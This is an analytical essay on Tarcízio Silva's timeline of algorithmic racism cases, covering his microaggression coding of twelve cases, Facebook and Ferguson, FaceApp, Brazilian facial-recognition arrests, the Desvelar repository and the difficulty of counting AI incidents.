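# Tarcízio Silva's timeline of algorithmic racism cases

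## What the timeline is and how it began

The *Linha do Tempo do Racismo Algorítmico* ("Timeline of Algorithmic Racism") is a public list, in Portuguese, of reported cases in which automated systems misrepresented racialized people or treated them worse than others. "Racialized" covers Black people, Indigenous people and any other group that a society sorts and ranks by race. The Brazilian communication researcher Tarcízio Silva compiled the list and published it on his blog, where it was online by June 2019. The cases are dated, involve systems such as search engines, photo apps and chatbots, and are generally based on a press report or a study.

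*Discriminação Algorítmica e Inclusão em Sistemas de Inteligência Artificial*, a law journal article on children's rights by Henriques and Sampaio (2021), describes Silva's timeline as a list that starts in 2010 and that Silva had updated to 2021. The problem predates 2010. In *Racismo Algorítmico em Plataformas Digitais*, a paper for a June 2019 conference, Silva wrote that research into racist bias on digital platforms had been growing for some fifteen years.

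In the same paper, Silva condensed twelve of his cases into a table, which gives a fair idea of what he counted as a case. In one, Google Photos labeled pictures of young Black people "gorilla"; a footnote cites the Guardian's report of July 2015. In another, image banks returned hardly any Black families. The footnote for that case cites Desabafo Social, a Brazilian collective that made videos of its own searches for words like "family" and "babies" on Shutterstock, Getty Images and two other picture agencies. Five of the twelve cases rest on academic work, including Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of Google's advertising system and Joy Buolamwini's tests of commercial face analysis. Six cite web pages. The remaining case, Twitter's decision not to ban white supremacist speech for fear of affecting Republican politicians, has no source listed.

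In this compact form, each case is a sentence about what a system did, usually with a reference. Silva doesn't say how many people were harmed, what the error rate was, or whether the company later fixed the system. Readers have to look for those details in the reference, which may not include them. The blog page probably held more. By 2020 Silva had given it a longer title, ending in *casos, dados e reações* ("cases, data and reactions").

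Relying on published reports also limits whose experiences the timeline can include, because someone has to notice a fault, document it and make it public before Silva can add it. Silva acknowledged this limit. He wrote that most of his cases came from people who had skilfully probed a system's interfaces or seized on a critical failure, and he asked what ordinary users notice from day to day and what tools they have to defend themselves.

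In the 2019 selection, only the Desabafo Social link leads to a Brazilian website, and most of the companies Silva names are American, though he was writing in Portuguese for a Brazilian conference. By 2024, Desvelar, his later project on racial justice in AI, had a digital repository that included Brazilian cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Racial Discrimination in Brazil* (2024), a report from the Brazilian internet research institute IRIS, cites the repository in a footnote.

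### Silva's research and the date of the first version

Silva has a master's degree in communication from the Federal University of Bahia. When he wrote the 2019 paper, he was a doctoral student in human and social sciences at the Federal University of ABC, in greater São Paulo, and a co-founder of IBPAD, a Brazilian institute for research and data analysis. The list came out of his doctoral research, *Dados, Algoritmos e Racialização em Plataformas Digitais* ("Data, Algorithms and Racialization on Digital Platforms"), according to a late 2019 article in the news outlet Brasil de Fato by Alex Hercog and Paulo Victor Melo, members of the media-rights collective Intervozes. They understood the research as aiming to show how racial bias runs through the whole production chain of social media, apps and AI.

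By 2023 the thesis had shifted to a more legal subject, the antiracist regulation of AI, according to the biographical note in Oliveira and Silva's chapter in *Tecnologias Emergentes* (2023). In 2022 Silva published a book, *Racismo Algorítmico: inteligência artificial e discriminação nas redes digitais*, with a scope well beyond social media. Brasil de Fato mentioned facial recognition, photo filters and lenders' credit models in its item on the launch. Silva was also a Mozilla Foundation fellow, in a programme that places technologists in civil society organisations across the Global South. Mozilla Foundation's *Tarcizio* (2022), a profile written during the fellowship, contains his fullest explanation in English of what he means by algorithmic racism.

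It is less certain when Silva first posted the list. The earliest firm evidence is a footnote in the 2019 paper, for a conference held from 26 to 28 June that year. In it, Silva wrote that he "maintains" a mapping of cases on his blog and linked to a page whose address already contained the Portuguese words for "algorithmic racism timeline". "Maintains" suggests that the list had existed for a while, but no source that cites it records how long. The list therefore began no later than June 2019, before Desvelar, which *Regimes discursivos de denúncia do racismo algorítmico na Algorithmic Justice League* (Araújo and Sales, 2026) dates to 2020.

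The date of the last update is also uncertain. Henriques and Sampaio consulted the blog page on 4 September 2021 and found it updated to that year, so Silva was still adding to it in 2021, after he had begun Desvelar. Desvelar's site now has its own interactive timeline. Cardoso, Vásquez and Lima (2024) analysed 145 cases from it, dated 2010 to 2024, in *Desvelando la Discriminación Algorítmica*. Both timelines start in 2010, which is consistent with the blog's cases having been moved to Desvelar's site but doesn't prove it.

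### Algorithmic racism and "bias"

Silva chose the cases with structural racism in mind, meaning racial inequality that institutions produce through their ordinary work, and not only individual prejudice. A bank with no bigoted employees may still turn down Black applicants more often because it scores people on savings and addresses, which earlier discrimination shaped. Silva takes a similar view from Syed Mustafa Ali, a scholar of race and computing, who sees racism as "a global socio-political system" rather than the exceptional conduct of people who break a non-racist norm.

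Silva uses the term "algorithmic racism" for the automation of that inequality through digital systems. He defined it more briefly to The Rio Times' *Algorithms* as "a technologization and automation of structural racism". It does not have to be intentional. In the 2019 paper, Silva quotes the American data journalist Meredith Broussard, who says that people build their unconscious biases into algorithms, rarely on purpose, but that this does not excuse data scientists.

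"Algorithmic bias" is the more common term in English. The Mozilla Foundation explains it as AI systems making decisions that are systematically unfair to people of colour, women, disabled people and other marginalised groups. Silva strongly prefers "racism". Engineers who speak of bias usually mean a technical fault that makes a system's output wrong more often for some groups than for others, and they try to fix it by finding and correcting the cause. Silva's term covers the technology and its data too, but also how deeply a society relies on automated systems and trusts them, which retraining cannot change.

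Other Brazilian writers use the Portuguese term more narrowly. Silvana Bahia, who coordinates PretaLab, an initiative to bring Black and Indigenous women into technology, told Brasil de Fato that algorithmic racism occurs when skewed information feeds and governs a mathematical or AI system. On that wording the natural cure is better information. (Bahia goes further elsewhere in the same article, warning that people are handing decisions to machines that deal in probabilities without taking this into account.)

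In some cases, better information would be enough. Sesc São Paulo (2019), a cultural institution, published an account of why face recognition had failed Black people so consistently, starting with how such systems learn. According to this account, most of what is called AI recognizes and reproduces patterns in existing databases. If the data come from an unequal world, the patterns are unequal too.

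FaceApp, a mobile app that alters selfies, is one of the cases in the 2019 paper. A filter meant to make faces more beautiful lightened the skin of users of African and Indian descent, probably because the network had learned beauty mostly from pale faces and so pushed any face towards paleness. The app's creator told the Guardian that the effect was unintended and blamed "training set bias". That explanation is plausible, and a training set with plenty of admired dark-skinned faces should stop the lightening. Silva objects to its use as an excuse, because the company had chosen the training data and designed the algorithm, and guides to good practice had already documented both responsibilities at length.

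When police use facial recognition, however, a more accurate system could do more harm. Police in Brazil made their first arrest using the technology at the Salvador carnival in March 2019. Hercog and Melo reported in Brasil de Fato that the Rede de Observatórios de Segurança, a network of researchers who monitor public security, had counted 151 such arrests in four states between March and October of that year. In the cases where the network had pictures or information on race, 90.5 per cent of those arrested were Black. Drug trafficking and robbery were the most common grounds for arrest, at 24 per cent each.

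Part of the complaint against these systems is plain inaccuracy. At a street festival in Feira de Santana, also in Bahia, cameras captured the faces of more than 1.3 million people and the software raised 903 alerts. Police executed 18 warrants and made 15 arrests, so that more than 96 per cent of the alerts led to nothing. (An alert without an arrest need not be a wrong match, since officers may simply have failed to reach the person, but the yield is poor on any reading.)

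Even if facial recognition made no wrong matches, the cameras would find exactly the people whom the police and courts had put on their lists, and find more of them. According to the Mozilla Foundation, about 56 per cent of Brazilians identify as Black, while Black and mixed-race people make up 67 per cent of prisoners. If the lists are skewed in the same direction, a perfect camera would reproduce that skew in arrests faster than a bad one. Silva told the foundation that facial recognition has no place in public spaces, "not just because it fails a lot" but because it can become a tool for incarcerating people. He also cited estimates that some 28 per cent of Brazilian prisoners are still awaiting judgment, so someone who is arrested can lose their liberty long before a court looks at the evidence.

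The 90.5 per cent figure leaves out everyone whose race the network could not establish. Some of the imbalance may also come from where the cameras stood, since Bahia, one of the four states, has one of the largest populations of African descent in the country. By Silva's definition, the camera is one of the means by which an unequal system of justice operates, and he argues that people who trust the machine are less likely to question the list of warrants behind it. A defender of the technology could reply that the courts, not the camera, are to blame for unjust warrants. Whether one accepts Silva's view depends largely on whether one thinks a tool can be judged apart from the institution that uses it. His is the better argument when a police force buys the camera to execute warrants.

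Brazilian legal scholars draw a similar distinction without Silva's vocabulary. Henriques and Sampaio use a typology from Laura Mendes and Marcela Mattiuzzo in which statistical error is only one source of algorithmic discrimination, alongside incorrect generalisation, the use of sensitive information and the limiting of people's rights. Mendes and Mattiuzzo argue that even a statistically sound generalisation can be prejudiced, because people deserve to be treated as individuals and not only as members of a group.

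Because Silva defines algorithmic racism broadly, the timeline includes Twitter's decision on white supremacist speech, the entry without a source. That decision was a policy choice, and an engineer looking for a fault in a model might never have counted it. Including it is consistent with Silva's definition, but it puts cases as different as FaceApp's filter and Twitter's policy on the same list. Readers have to work out from the underlying report which of them new training data could fix.

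## Silva's first analyses of the cases, 2019 to 2020

In his June 2019 paper, Silva classified twelve of his cases as racial microaggressions. The term comes from American psychiatry and psychology and means a routine message or act, intended or not, that conveys racial insult or disregard. Silva thought research on online racism had concentrated on what people write to each other. He cites Luiz Valério Trindade's work on Facebook in Brazil, which found that 81 per cent of the victims of racism there were middle-class women and that 76.2 per cent of the abusers had no earlier relationship with their victims. Silva wanted a vocabulary for harm that comes from indexing, ranking and image processing, where it is often hard to identify the abuser or the text that such studies rely on.

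### Where the scheme comes from

The psychiatrist Chester Pierce proposed the concept in 1969 and 1970. Psychiatrists already studied people's defence mechanisms, and he wanted them to pay similar attention to the "offensive mechanisms" of groups that oppress others. Pierce described most offensive actions as "subtle and stunning" rather than crippling, and thought they did damage because they never stopped. In 1977 he and his colleagues applied the idea to television commercials, so it had been used in media research long before Silva applied it to software.

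Derald Wing Sue, a psychologist, later divided microaggressions into three categories. A microinsult is a rude or insensitive message that demeans someone's racial heritage. A microinvalidation denies or nullifies what a person thinks, feels or has lived through. A microassault is an explicit attack meant to hurt, such as name-calling or deliberate discrimination. "Micro" refers to how common these acts are and to the individual or local level at which they happen, not to how severe they are. At that level, the offender can usually dispute the intention ("it was just a joke").

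Silva took two more categories from the model of online racism that Tynes, Lozada and colleagues present in *From Racial Microaggressions to Hate Crimes*, which draws on surveys and interviews with adolescents of colour. Miseducation covers online learning materials that demean people of colour or leave them out, mostly without intent. Misinformation covers false information, whether or not the sender knows it is false. English has a separate word, "disinformation", for the deliberate kind, but Silva uses the Portuguese *desinformação* for both, because intent is hard to prove when it is spread across platforms and algorithms. Tynes and colleagues had included racism built into algorithms in their definition, so the model already covered software. Silva applied it to published reports about systems, whereas they had asked people about their experiences.

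Besides the category, Silva gives each case at least one type, which describes the content of the message. He explains seven types: assumption of criminality, denial of racial realities, assumption of intellectual inferiority, pathologisation of cultural values, exoticisation, denial of citizenship, and exclusion or isolation. The Brazilian form of denying racial realities is the old claim that the country is a "racial democracy". Here is how he coded the twelve cases in 2019.

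| Case | Type of microaggression | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Google's system lets companies show crime-related ads specifically to African Americans | Assumption of criminality | Microinsult |
| Google Images returns hypersexualised results for searches such as "black girls" | Exoticisation; denial of citizenship | Microinsult |
| Facebook hides protests against racist police violence | Denial of racial realities | Microinvalidation |
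| Google Photos tags pictures of young Black people "gorilla" | Denial of citizenship | Microinsult |
| Microsoft's chatbot turns racist in less than a day | Various | Microinsult |
| Conversational robots fail to find a Black woman's face; vision systems get Black women's gender and age wrong | Denial of citizenship; exclusion and isolation | Microinvalidation |
| Image banks make Black families and people invisible | Denial of racial realities | Microinvalidation; misinformation |
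| Selfie app equates beauty with whiteness | Exoticisation; exclusion and isolation | Microinsult; microinvalidation |
| Computer vision services mistake Black hair for wigs | Exoticisation | Microinvalidation; miseducation |
| Language-processing tools are biased against Black language and topics | Pathologisation of cultural values | Miseducation |
| Facial emotion analysis gives Black athletes negative labels | Assumption of criminality | Microinsult |
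| Twitter decides not to ban white supremacist speech, to spare Republican politicians | Denial of racial realities; exclusion | Miseducation; misinformation |

Six cases count as microinsults and five as microinvalidations, with FaceApp in both groups. No case is a microassault, and none involves the assumption of intellectual inferiority, a type that Silva considers especially relevant to education.

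### Three cases in detail

In the summer of 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer in New York, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the "gorilla" label from the app. In 2018 Wired magazine found that searching the app for "gorilla" still returned nothing, even in a collection that contained photographs of gorillas.

Silva codes the case as a microinsult. This fits Sue's definition closely, because comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult. His choice of type, "denial of citizenship", is harder to explain. Silva uses that type for treating members of a minority as if they did not belong in the country, and for giving the dominant group better service as consumers. A photo app that works properly only for white customers might count as the latter. But the label dehumanised two people, and Silva's scheme has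 no type for that.

Silva's account of the Ferguson case differs from that of the scholar he relies on, Zeynep Tufekci, who studies social movements. On 9 August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, and nightly protests followed. According to Silva, Facebook was then testing "Top Trends", a list of the most discussed subjects, and Ferguson did not appear in it although the press and social media were full of the story. He explains the omission by quoting Tufekci's 2015 article in the Colorado Technology Law Journal about the opaque formula Facebook used to decide what was relevant.

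Tufekci's own observation was about Facebook's News Feed, the stream of posts on a user's main page. In *What Happens to #Ferguson Affects Ferguson*, Tufekci (2014) recalled that the protests had taken over her Twitter screen, but when she switched to Facebook, she scrolled and refreshed and found nothing about them. She had a similar mix of friends on both. By morning her Facebook feed was full of Ferguson, including many posts that friends had apparently written the night before. The trending list she discussed in the same piece was Twitter's. Ferguson trended there mostly in certain areas and only briefly nationwide. She thought this was almost certainly because the algorithm rewarded sudden spikes, and the national conversation had been building for days.

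Evidence about Facebook's trending list is mixed. The Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people poured iced water over themselves for charity, dominated the list over the following weekend, according to International Business Times' *Ferguson On Facebook And Twitter* (2014). But when BuzzFeed's editorial staff compared 38 accounts for *How Ferguson Exposed Facebook's Breaking News Problem* (2014), Ferguson was trending on 21 of them, often well below preseason football and Taylor Swift. An informal poll of journalists is a weak sample, but it shows that Ferguson was not missing from everyone's list. The list also may not have been produced by an algorithm alone. Facebook later faced accusations of bias over the list's human curators, as Nieman Lab (2016) reported.

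In *How News Flows on Social Media*, an extract from her 2017 book, Tufekci convincingly attributes the gap in the News Feed to the "Like" button, then the main signal that users could send. People readily "like" a friend shrieking under iced water, but few will "like" a report of a teenager's death. Posts about Ferguson therefore drew few likes, and the algorithm showed them to fewer people, who then had less chance to react, which pushed the posts down further. She rejects the idea that Facebook's staff plotted to bury the movement.

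Users' choice of friends is a rival explanation, which Zuckerman (2014) discussed that August in *Self-segregation on social networks and the implications for the Ferguson, MO story*. People whose friends weren't discussing Ferguson would have seen little of it under any algorithm. This may explain why many feeds lacked posts about Ferguson, but it doesn't explain Tufekci's. When she tried to make Facebook show posts in chronological order, she found that some of her friends had been writing about the protests all along.

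In reply, a Facebook spokesperson told BuzzFeed News only that Trending Topics did not influence what a person saw in the News Feed. A product manager answered complaints about the lack of hard news by saying that the company was "actually working on it". In September 2014 Facebook adjusted the feed to favour timely stories, and Poynter (2014) connected this change with the Ferguson criticism. Facebook later began to count the time a user spent looking at a story, and in 2016 it added reactions such as "sad" and "angry". It dropped the trending list in 2018.

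Silva codes the case as a microinvalidation that denies racial realities. The code fits despite the confusion over which part of Facebook was at fault, because a Black user who found no trace of the protests would have received the same message either way. The right repair, however, depends on which part was at fault. An "angry" button may help a feed that ranks posts by likes, but it doesn't affect an editor's choice of trending topics.

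Silva's table lists FaceApp's "beauty" filter, which lightened dark skin, under two types and two categories. He saw the filter as new because it whitened a user's own face and presented the result as an improvement, whereas older media, and later image banks and search engines, left Black people out or portrayed them badly.

FaceApp blamed its training data and promised a complete fix. Silva returned to this response in *Controvérsias sobre danos algorítmicos* (Silveira and Silva, 2020), written with Sergio Amadeu da Silveira, a political scientist at the Federal University of ABC. They point out that FaceApp's chief executive, Yaroslav Goncharov, had admitted that the company built the training set itself. In August 2017, four months after the apology, the app launched a feature that simulated other races, and in 2019 users noticed that a new ageing filter also whitened their skin and features.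 In its apology, the company had treated the fault as an accident in one filter, which is difficult to believe after the third episode.

### How well the coding holds up

Silva calls his taxonomy tentative, and it is better read as an interpretation than as a measurement. He gives no rules for assigning the codes, reports no second coder, and discusses only four of the twelve cases at any length. When he reprinted the paper as a chapter in *Comunidades, Algoritmos e Ativismos Digitais* (Silva, 2020), he appears to have changed one code without comment. The wig case, which rests on a study he took part in, goes from microinvalidation and miseducation to microinsult and microinvalidation. Either pair is defensible, which makes it hard to treat the codes as measurements.

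Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post openly racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Silva classifies the case as a microinsult, though abuse this explicit looks like a microassault. Perhaps he does so because a microassault requires an intention to hurt, which a chatbot lacks. The users who taught it certainly had that intention. If this is his reason, the classification has another weakness, because its category for the gravest attacks can never apply to a machine, whatever it writes.

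Twitter's decision on white supremacist speech fits the list poorly in a different way. Silva introduces the twelve cases as examples from advertising systems, image search, language processing, computer vision and chatbots, but a moderation policy is none of these, and neither is Facebook's ranking of news. In the 2020 chapter, Silva cites a source missing from the first version, a Business Insider article of April 2019 about an algorithmic crackdown on white supremacy that might have caught Republican politicians. The case therefore does involve an algorithm, but the complaint is that Twitter chose not to use it.

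The case makes sense if Silva's unit is the platform, meaning the software together with the company's rules and decisions. His abstract supports that reading, since it lists "rules of use" with visibility, classification and surveillance among the things that automated and semi-automated systems govern. This is a reasonable criterion for a study of racism, because users suffer the effects of a platform as a whole. But almost any technology company decision with unequal racial effects could qualify, and Silva does not set a limit. Later in 2019, Hercog and Melo repeated nine of his examples in Brasil de Fato but left out Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter, without giving a reason.

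Psychologists were meanwhile debating the concept of microaggressions. In 2017 Scott Lilienfeld, an American clinical psychologist, published a critique in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. He accepted that subtle prejudice exists and can hurt. But he argued that microaggressions were too loosely defined, that the research relied too heavily on people's own reports, and that the evidence of harm to mental health was too weak to justify the training programmes then spreading through universities and companies. Monnica Williams, also a clinical psychologist, replied in the same journal in 2020. She offered a tighter definition and cited studies that found that members of minorities largely agreed on what counts as a microaggression, and that people who experienced more of them had worse mental health.

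Silva's bibliography does not include Lilienfeld's article, and some of it hardly applies to his work. Silva uses published cases, so anyone can check, for example, whether an app used the word "gorilla". He also cites a review of research methods by Lau and Williams (2010), which recommends archival records where the accuracy of personal reports is in doubt. Lilienfeld's complaint about loose definitions does apply, as the wig case suggests. So does the question of harm, because Silva gives no evidence of how the people in his twelve cases were affected. He cites research suggesting that people who only witness online racism may suffer too, but a test of his argument would have to begin with ordinary users.

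### How companies answered

In the July 2020 article, Silveira and Silva analysed the companies' excuses rather than the systems. They chose eight public statements or press reports from 2017 to 2019, all about cases that had attracted public attention and to which the company had replied. Because the sample excludes companies that did not reply, it can show what kinds of defence exist but not how common they are.

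The article never mentions the timeline, and only three of the eight overlap with the 2019 table: FaceApp's apology, and the replies of Microsoft and IBM to *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that found commercial face analysis least accurate for Black women. A fourth concerns Google's image results for "beautiful braids" and "ugly braids", a comparison that went viral in Brazil in July 2019, after Silva's conference paper. The other four are not about race and widen the subject from algorithmic racism to algorithmic harm. Three deal with YouTube and children, and one with pornographic results for the word "lesbian".

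Silveira and Silva found that companies used three main defences. YouTube presented its system as always being improved. When accused of recommending videos of children to paedophiles, it said it had been making "regular improvements" to its classifier for more than two years. Google, asked about the braids, said search results may reflect stereotypes on the internet and in the real world because of how some authors create and label their content. FaceApp and IBM limited their responses to technical details. IBM replied to *Gender Shades* that its service now used different training data, and published lower error rates from its own partial replication. It did not mention one of the study's main findings, that the two public image collections the industry used most were heavily skewed.

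The mirror defence is partly true, since Google does not write the pages it indexes. But after a French campaign against pornographic results for "lesbian", Google changed its algorithm, and Pandu Nayak, its vice-president for search quality, called the old results "terrible". This weakens the defence, because if Google can reorder the results for one word, it is also choosing how to rank the results for others.

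In Brazil, Google apologised over the braids to "those who felt" affected or offended, and added that people of all races and groups could be affected. In late 2019, users found that searching for "black woman teaching" in Portuguese produced mainly pornography. Searches for "woman teaching" or "white woman teaching" did not, according to Brasil de Fato. Google admitted that the results fell below its standards and promised to look for a solution, but also suggested that users turn on SafeSearch, a filter for hiding pornography from minors.

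Silveira and Silva conclude from the contrast that companies respond differently depending on nationality, race and class. The responses clearly differ in tone, but a handful of statements cannot establish the cause. The French case involved an organised campaign and a reply from a senior executive, and either could explain why that reply was franker.

They conclude more broadly that a company is responsible for a system from its planning and training through to its effects on society, and that neither trade secrecy nor the difficulty of explaining a neural network removes that responsibility. FaceApp is their best evidence, because the company had itself made the data it blamed. The YouTube example is less damning, because a promise to keep improving a system is evasive only if the improvement never comes, and outsiders can sometimes check whether it does. For example, the *Gender Shades*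 researchers sent the companies their results before publication and gave them time to react. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later retested the same systems and reported in 2019 that the error rates had fallen, though their figures contradicted IBM's own published figures.

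## From a blog page to the Desvelar repository, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Silva announced a newsletter on the blog that hosted his timeline. He called it *Desvelar*, Portuguese for "to unveil", with the subtitle "knowledge about technology and society". *Regimes discursivos de denúncia do racismo algorítmico* (Araújo and Sales, 2026) dates the start of the whole Desvelar project to that year and lists the announcement in its references.

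The project soon expanded beyond the newsletter. In 2023 Desvelar and IBPAD, the research institute Silva had co-founded, published the book containing Oliveira and Silva's chapter. The book's catalogue entry lists ancestry, decoloniality, internet governance and Afro-Brazilian identity among its subjects. Mozilla Foundation's *Breaking Bias*, an article based on an interview with Silva during his fellowship, lists Desvelar among Brazilian research and advocacy groups, along with O Panóptico, which monitors facial recognition.

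By October 2025, when Araújo and Sales collected their material, Desvelar's website had a page about the project, a library of reports, books and articles, and a section called *quero agir* ("I want to act"). The cases were in a section on "algorithmic discrimination and harm", where Desvelar invited visitors to look through "cases, press reports and data" on an interactive timeline. This wording resembles the title of Silva's old blog page, which ended in "cases, data and reactions". Desvelar left "reactions" out of the label, but said the purpose of the archive was for people to publicise and analyse the cases "so that we can react collectively" to the harm.

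The section's name is broader than the blog's, since "discrimination and harm" could include sexism or unfair treatment of disabled people with no racial element. The scope may have changed less than the name. IRIS calls the page a repository on algorithmic racism, and Cardoso and colleagues use the same term when they introduce their study of its cases.

It is uncertain when the repository went online. IRIS cited its address in 2024. Silva linked to the same address in *Inteligência Artificial Responsável*, slides for a Senate hearing on AI held no earlier than October 2023.

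It is also unclear whether Silva carried the blog's entries over, who maintains the repository now, and when anyone last updated it. Araújo and Sales don't address these questions. The shared starting year of 2010 and the similar wording make a transfer likely, but only an entry-by-entry comparison of the two lists would settle it. In the Senate slides, Silva gives "Desvelar researcher" as one of his seven affiliations and names no colleagues on the project. The cases that Cardoso and colleagues analysed run to 2024, so someone was probably still adding to the repository that year. Without the date of the last update, readers can't tell whether a gap at the end of the timeline means that few cases occurred or that nobody was adding them.

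### Documented cases and users' own reports

Araújo and Sales compared Desvelar with the Algorithmic Justice League, the American organisation that Joy Buolamwini founded in 2016. They chose eight texts from each website and examined how each organisation names the problem, where it gets its authority, how it connects knowledge with action, and what view of technology and society it works from. They were looking for what they call "discursive regimes", meaning fairly stable sets of categories, kinds of evidence and sources of authority through which people recognise and argue about a problem.

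On their reading, the League writes mainly about harm and accountability. It offers four principles for judging an AI system: affirmative consent, meaningful transparency, continuous oversight and accountability, and actionable critique. It presents its origin as Buolamwini's discovery that software struggled to find her face, but not those of her lighter-skinned colleagues, and then recognised a face she had drawn on her palm. Desvelar starts from Brazilian history instead. It writes about structural racism, racial justice and human rights, and describes AI as replicating discrimination that already exists in Brazil.

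The mission statements do differ in this way, but the contrast is weaker in the cases. Desvelar's case section has the word *danos* ("harms") in its heading and refers to "observed harms" in its text, so the vocabulary that Araújo and Sales associate with the League also appears in Desvelar's archive. They began with the hypothesis that both organisations combine science, activism and social justice, and they report that the texts confirmed it. That result was almost certain given the organisations they had picked. They analysed only what the two organisations publish about themselves, so they could not test what either has achieved.

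Their comparison is more useful on the kinds of evidence the two organisations collect. Desvelar gathers episodes that are already documented. In its "Harm Report" section, the League asks users to describe their own experiences, including "both your successes and challenges with algorithmic systems".

A documented case is easier to check. For example, anyone who doubts that Google Photos labelled two Black people "gorillas" can read the press coverage and Google's apology. But a form like the League's can reach people whose experiences would never make the news, so it comes closer to answering Silva's 2019 question about what ordinary users notice from day to day.

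Users' reports are limited because one person rarely sees enough to identify discrimination. If a bank's software turns down a Black applicant for a loan, the applicant sees the refusal but not the decision on a white applicant with the same income and debts. The applicant's report may be truthful and still not show whether race made a difference. To find out, a researcher would need records of many decisions, including the applicants' race and finances.

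Neither method is likely to capture harm that the people affected do not recognise. In an example Silva gave the Mozilla Foundation, start-ups have collected biometric data from people receiving help from food distribution projects in Brazil. Brazilian data protection law relies heavily on informed consent. The recipients do consent, but Silva says they do so out of hunger, without really weighing the consequences. No system has malfunctioned and the recipients have little reason to complain, so the practice may not lead to a news story or a user's report.

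### What 145 cases can show

In December 2024, Cardoso and colleagues published an article in *Organicom*, a Brazilian communication journal. They start from the observation that few organisations publicly denounce algorithmic racism. They present a map of 145 cases, dated 2010 to 2024, that Desvelar had compiled, and apply thematic analysis, a qualitative method in which researchers label recurring subjects in their material and group the labels into themes. They emphasise that spaces for communication are important for publicising and denouncing the effects of AI as it spreads.

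The 145 cases are reasonable evidence for that conclusion, because they show that activists have built a public record where few organisations were keeping one. They are much less useful for estimating how common algorithmic racism is, because they average about ten a year over fifteen years, far too few to include every harmful event involving search engines, social media and police cameras. The Rede de Observatórios da Segurança counted more facial-recognition arrests in its 2019 study alone than Desvelar had cases for the whole period. The two figures don't conflict, since one case in the repository could cover the entire study.

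A rise in the number of cases would be just as hard to interpret. The number for any year is roughly the product of three quantities:

cases = harmful events × share reported publicly × share of those reports that the compilers find and include

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 harmful events occur in a year, journalists report 2 per cent of them, and the compilers include half of those reports. That gives ten cases, about Desvelar's average. If journalists report 4 per cent instead, the list grows to twenty cases with no increase in harm. It would also grow to twenty if harmful events fell by half and the share reported rose to 8 per cent.

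All three quantities have probably changed since 2010. There are certainly more systems. Brazilian police made their first facial-recognition arrest in 2019, and by April 2025 the country had 376 active facial-recognition projects in public security, according to *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey by the federal public defender's office and the research centre CESeC. Those projects could monitor nearly 83 million people, about 40 per cent of the population. Reporters and researchers have also had better examples of what to look for since *Gender Shades* in 2018. Desvelar did not exist before 2020, so its compilers had to gather the first ten years of cases retrospectively or take them from Silva's blog. Events that received little coverage in those years would have been harder to find later.

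The share of harm that gets reported also varies from one technology to another. Silva told the Mozilla Foundation that many large antiracist organisations in Brazil are busy with more urgent problems, above all the killing of young Black people. Facial recognition has been the exception among technology issues because it is connected with death and police violence. A wrongful arrest is therefore more likely to attract campaigners, and perhaps reporters, than an advertising system that shows Black users fewer job offers. If facial recognition turned out to be the largest group in the repository, this might be because it does the most harm or because more people are watching it. Breakdowns by country or sector have the same problem, since a country with many technology reporters will tend to supply more cases.

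### Counts with a known denominator

The Rede's study avoids some of these problems because its researchers counted one kind of event, arrests made with facial recognition, in named states over a fixed period. They could therefore calculate the proportion of Black people among those arrested whose race they could establish. A collection of notable cases cannot provide such a proportion, since its compilers choose many of the cases because they involve race.

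Even so, researchers cannot tell from a count of arrests how often the cameras were wrong. They also need to know how many faces the system scanned and how many alerts it raised. The figures from the street festival in Feira de Santana include both, and show about seven alerts for every 10,000 faces. If researchers also knew which alerts were mistaken and the race of the people concerned, they could compare error rates between groups.

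For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested how accurately three commercial services classified people as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The worst service misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8 per cent. These rates have a clear denominator because everyone in the set was tested. But they don't show how many people suffered from such mistakes, which depends on who used the services and for what.

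For systems already in use, police forces and companies hold most of the missing numbers. In his Senate slides, Silva quotes the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which commits states to collecting, compiling and publishing data on the victims of racism. He also cites a United Nations report that calls on public authorities to use only systems that outsiders can audit. A volunteer archive could not meet either obligation for the state.

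### What other databases count

In the same slides, Silva links to both Desvelar's case page and the AI Incident Database, an international collection of reported AI harms that went online in 2020. Its editors define an incident as a case where an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. They group all reports about one event under a single incident number, so a widely covered failure counts only once. They keep a separate category, "issues", for harms that have not yet occurred or been detected.

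Some of Silva's 2019 cases easily meet this definition, including Google Photos' "gorilla" label and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which are in the database. Others would be harder to classify. A laboratory test that finds a system less accurate for Black women might count only as an issue until the system harms someone, and Twitter's decision on white supremacist speech would also fit awkwardly. The database is broader in other respects, because it includes accidents with self-driving cars and many other harms unrelated to race. Comparing its total with Desvelar's 145 would therefore mean very little.

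A written definition makes the editors' decisions more consistent, but it does not settle how to count incidents. Kevin Paeth and colleagues, who work on the database, reviewed more than 750 of its incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025). They found that some patterns of incident are ambiguous and therefore difficult to index, and concluded that uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable. In one of the Brazilian cases, Google returned pornography for "black woman teaching". An editor could count that fault as one incident, as one for every month it lasted, or as one for every person who saw the results. Each choice is defensible, and the totals would be very different.

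The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another collection, the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in news articles. It therefore depends much less on what a few compilers read. It still misses events that no journalist covers, and more press interest in AI can also raise the total even if the systems behave no worse.

Defenders of case collections can reply that frequency often doesn't matter. One well-documented case proves that a kind of harm can happen, which refutes a company's claim that it cannot. Once people know that a photo app has labelled Black people as gorillas, they don't need an error rate to conclude that the company should have tested it better. Each case still has to be checked for accuracy, as the confusion over Facebook and Ferguson shows.

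Silva's Senate slides rely on this kind of argument. He claims that people are documenting harms at an accelerating pace, and that enough is now known about which uses of AI carry unacceptable harm or risk. Faster documentation does not prove that harm itself is accelerating. The second claim is better supported, because a varied collection of cases is good evidence about kinds of use.

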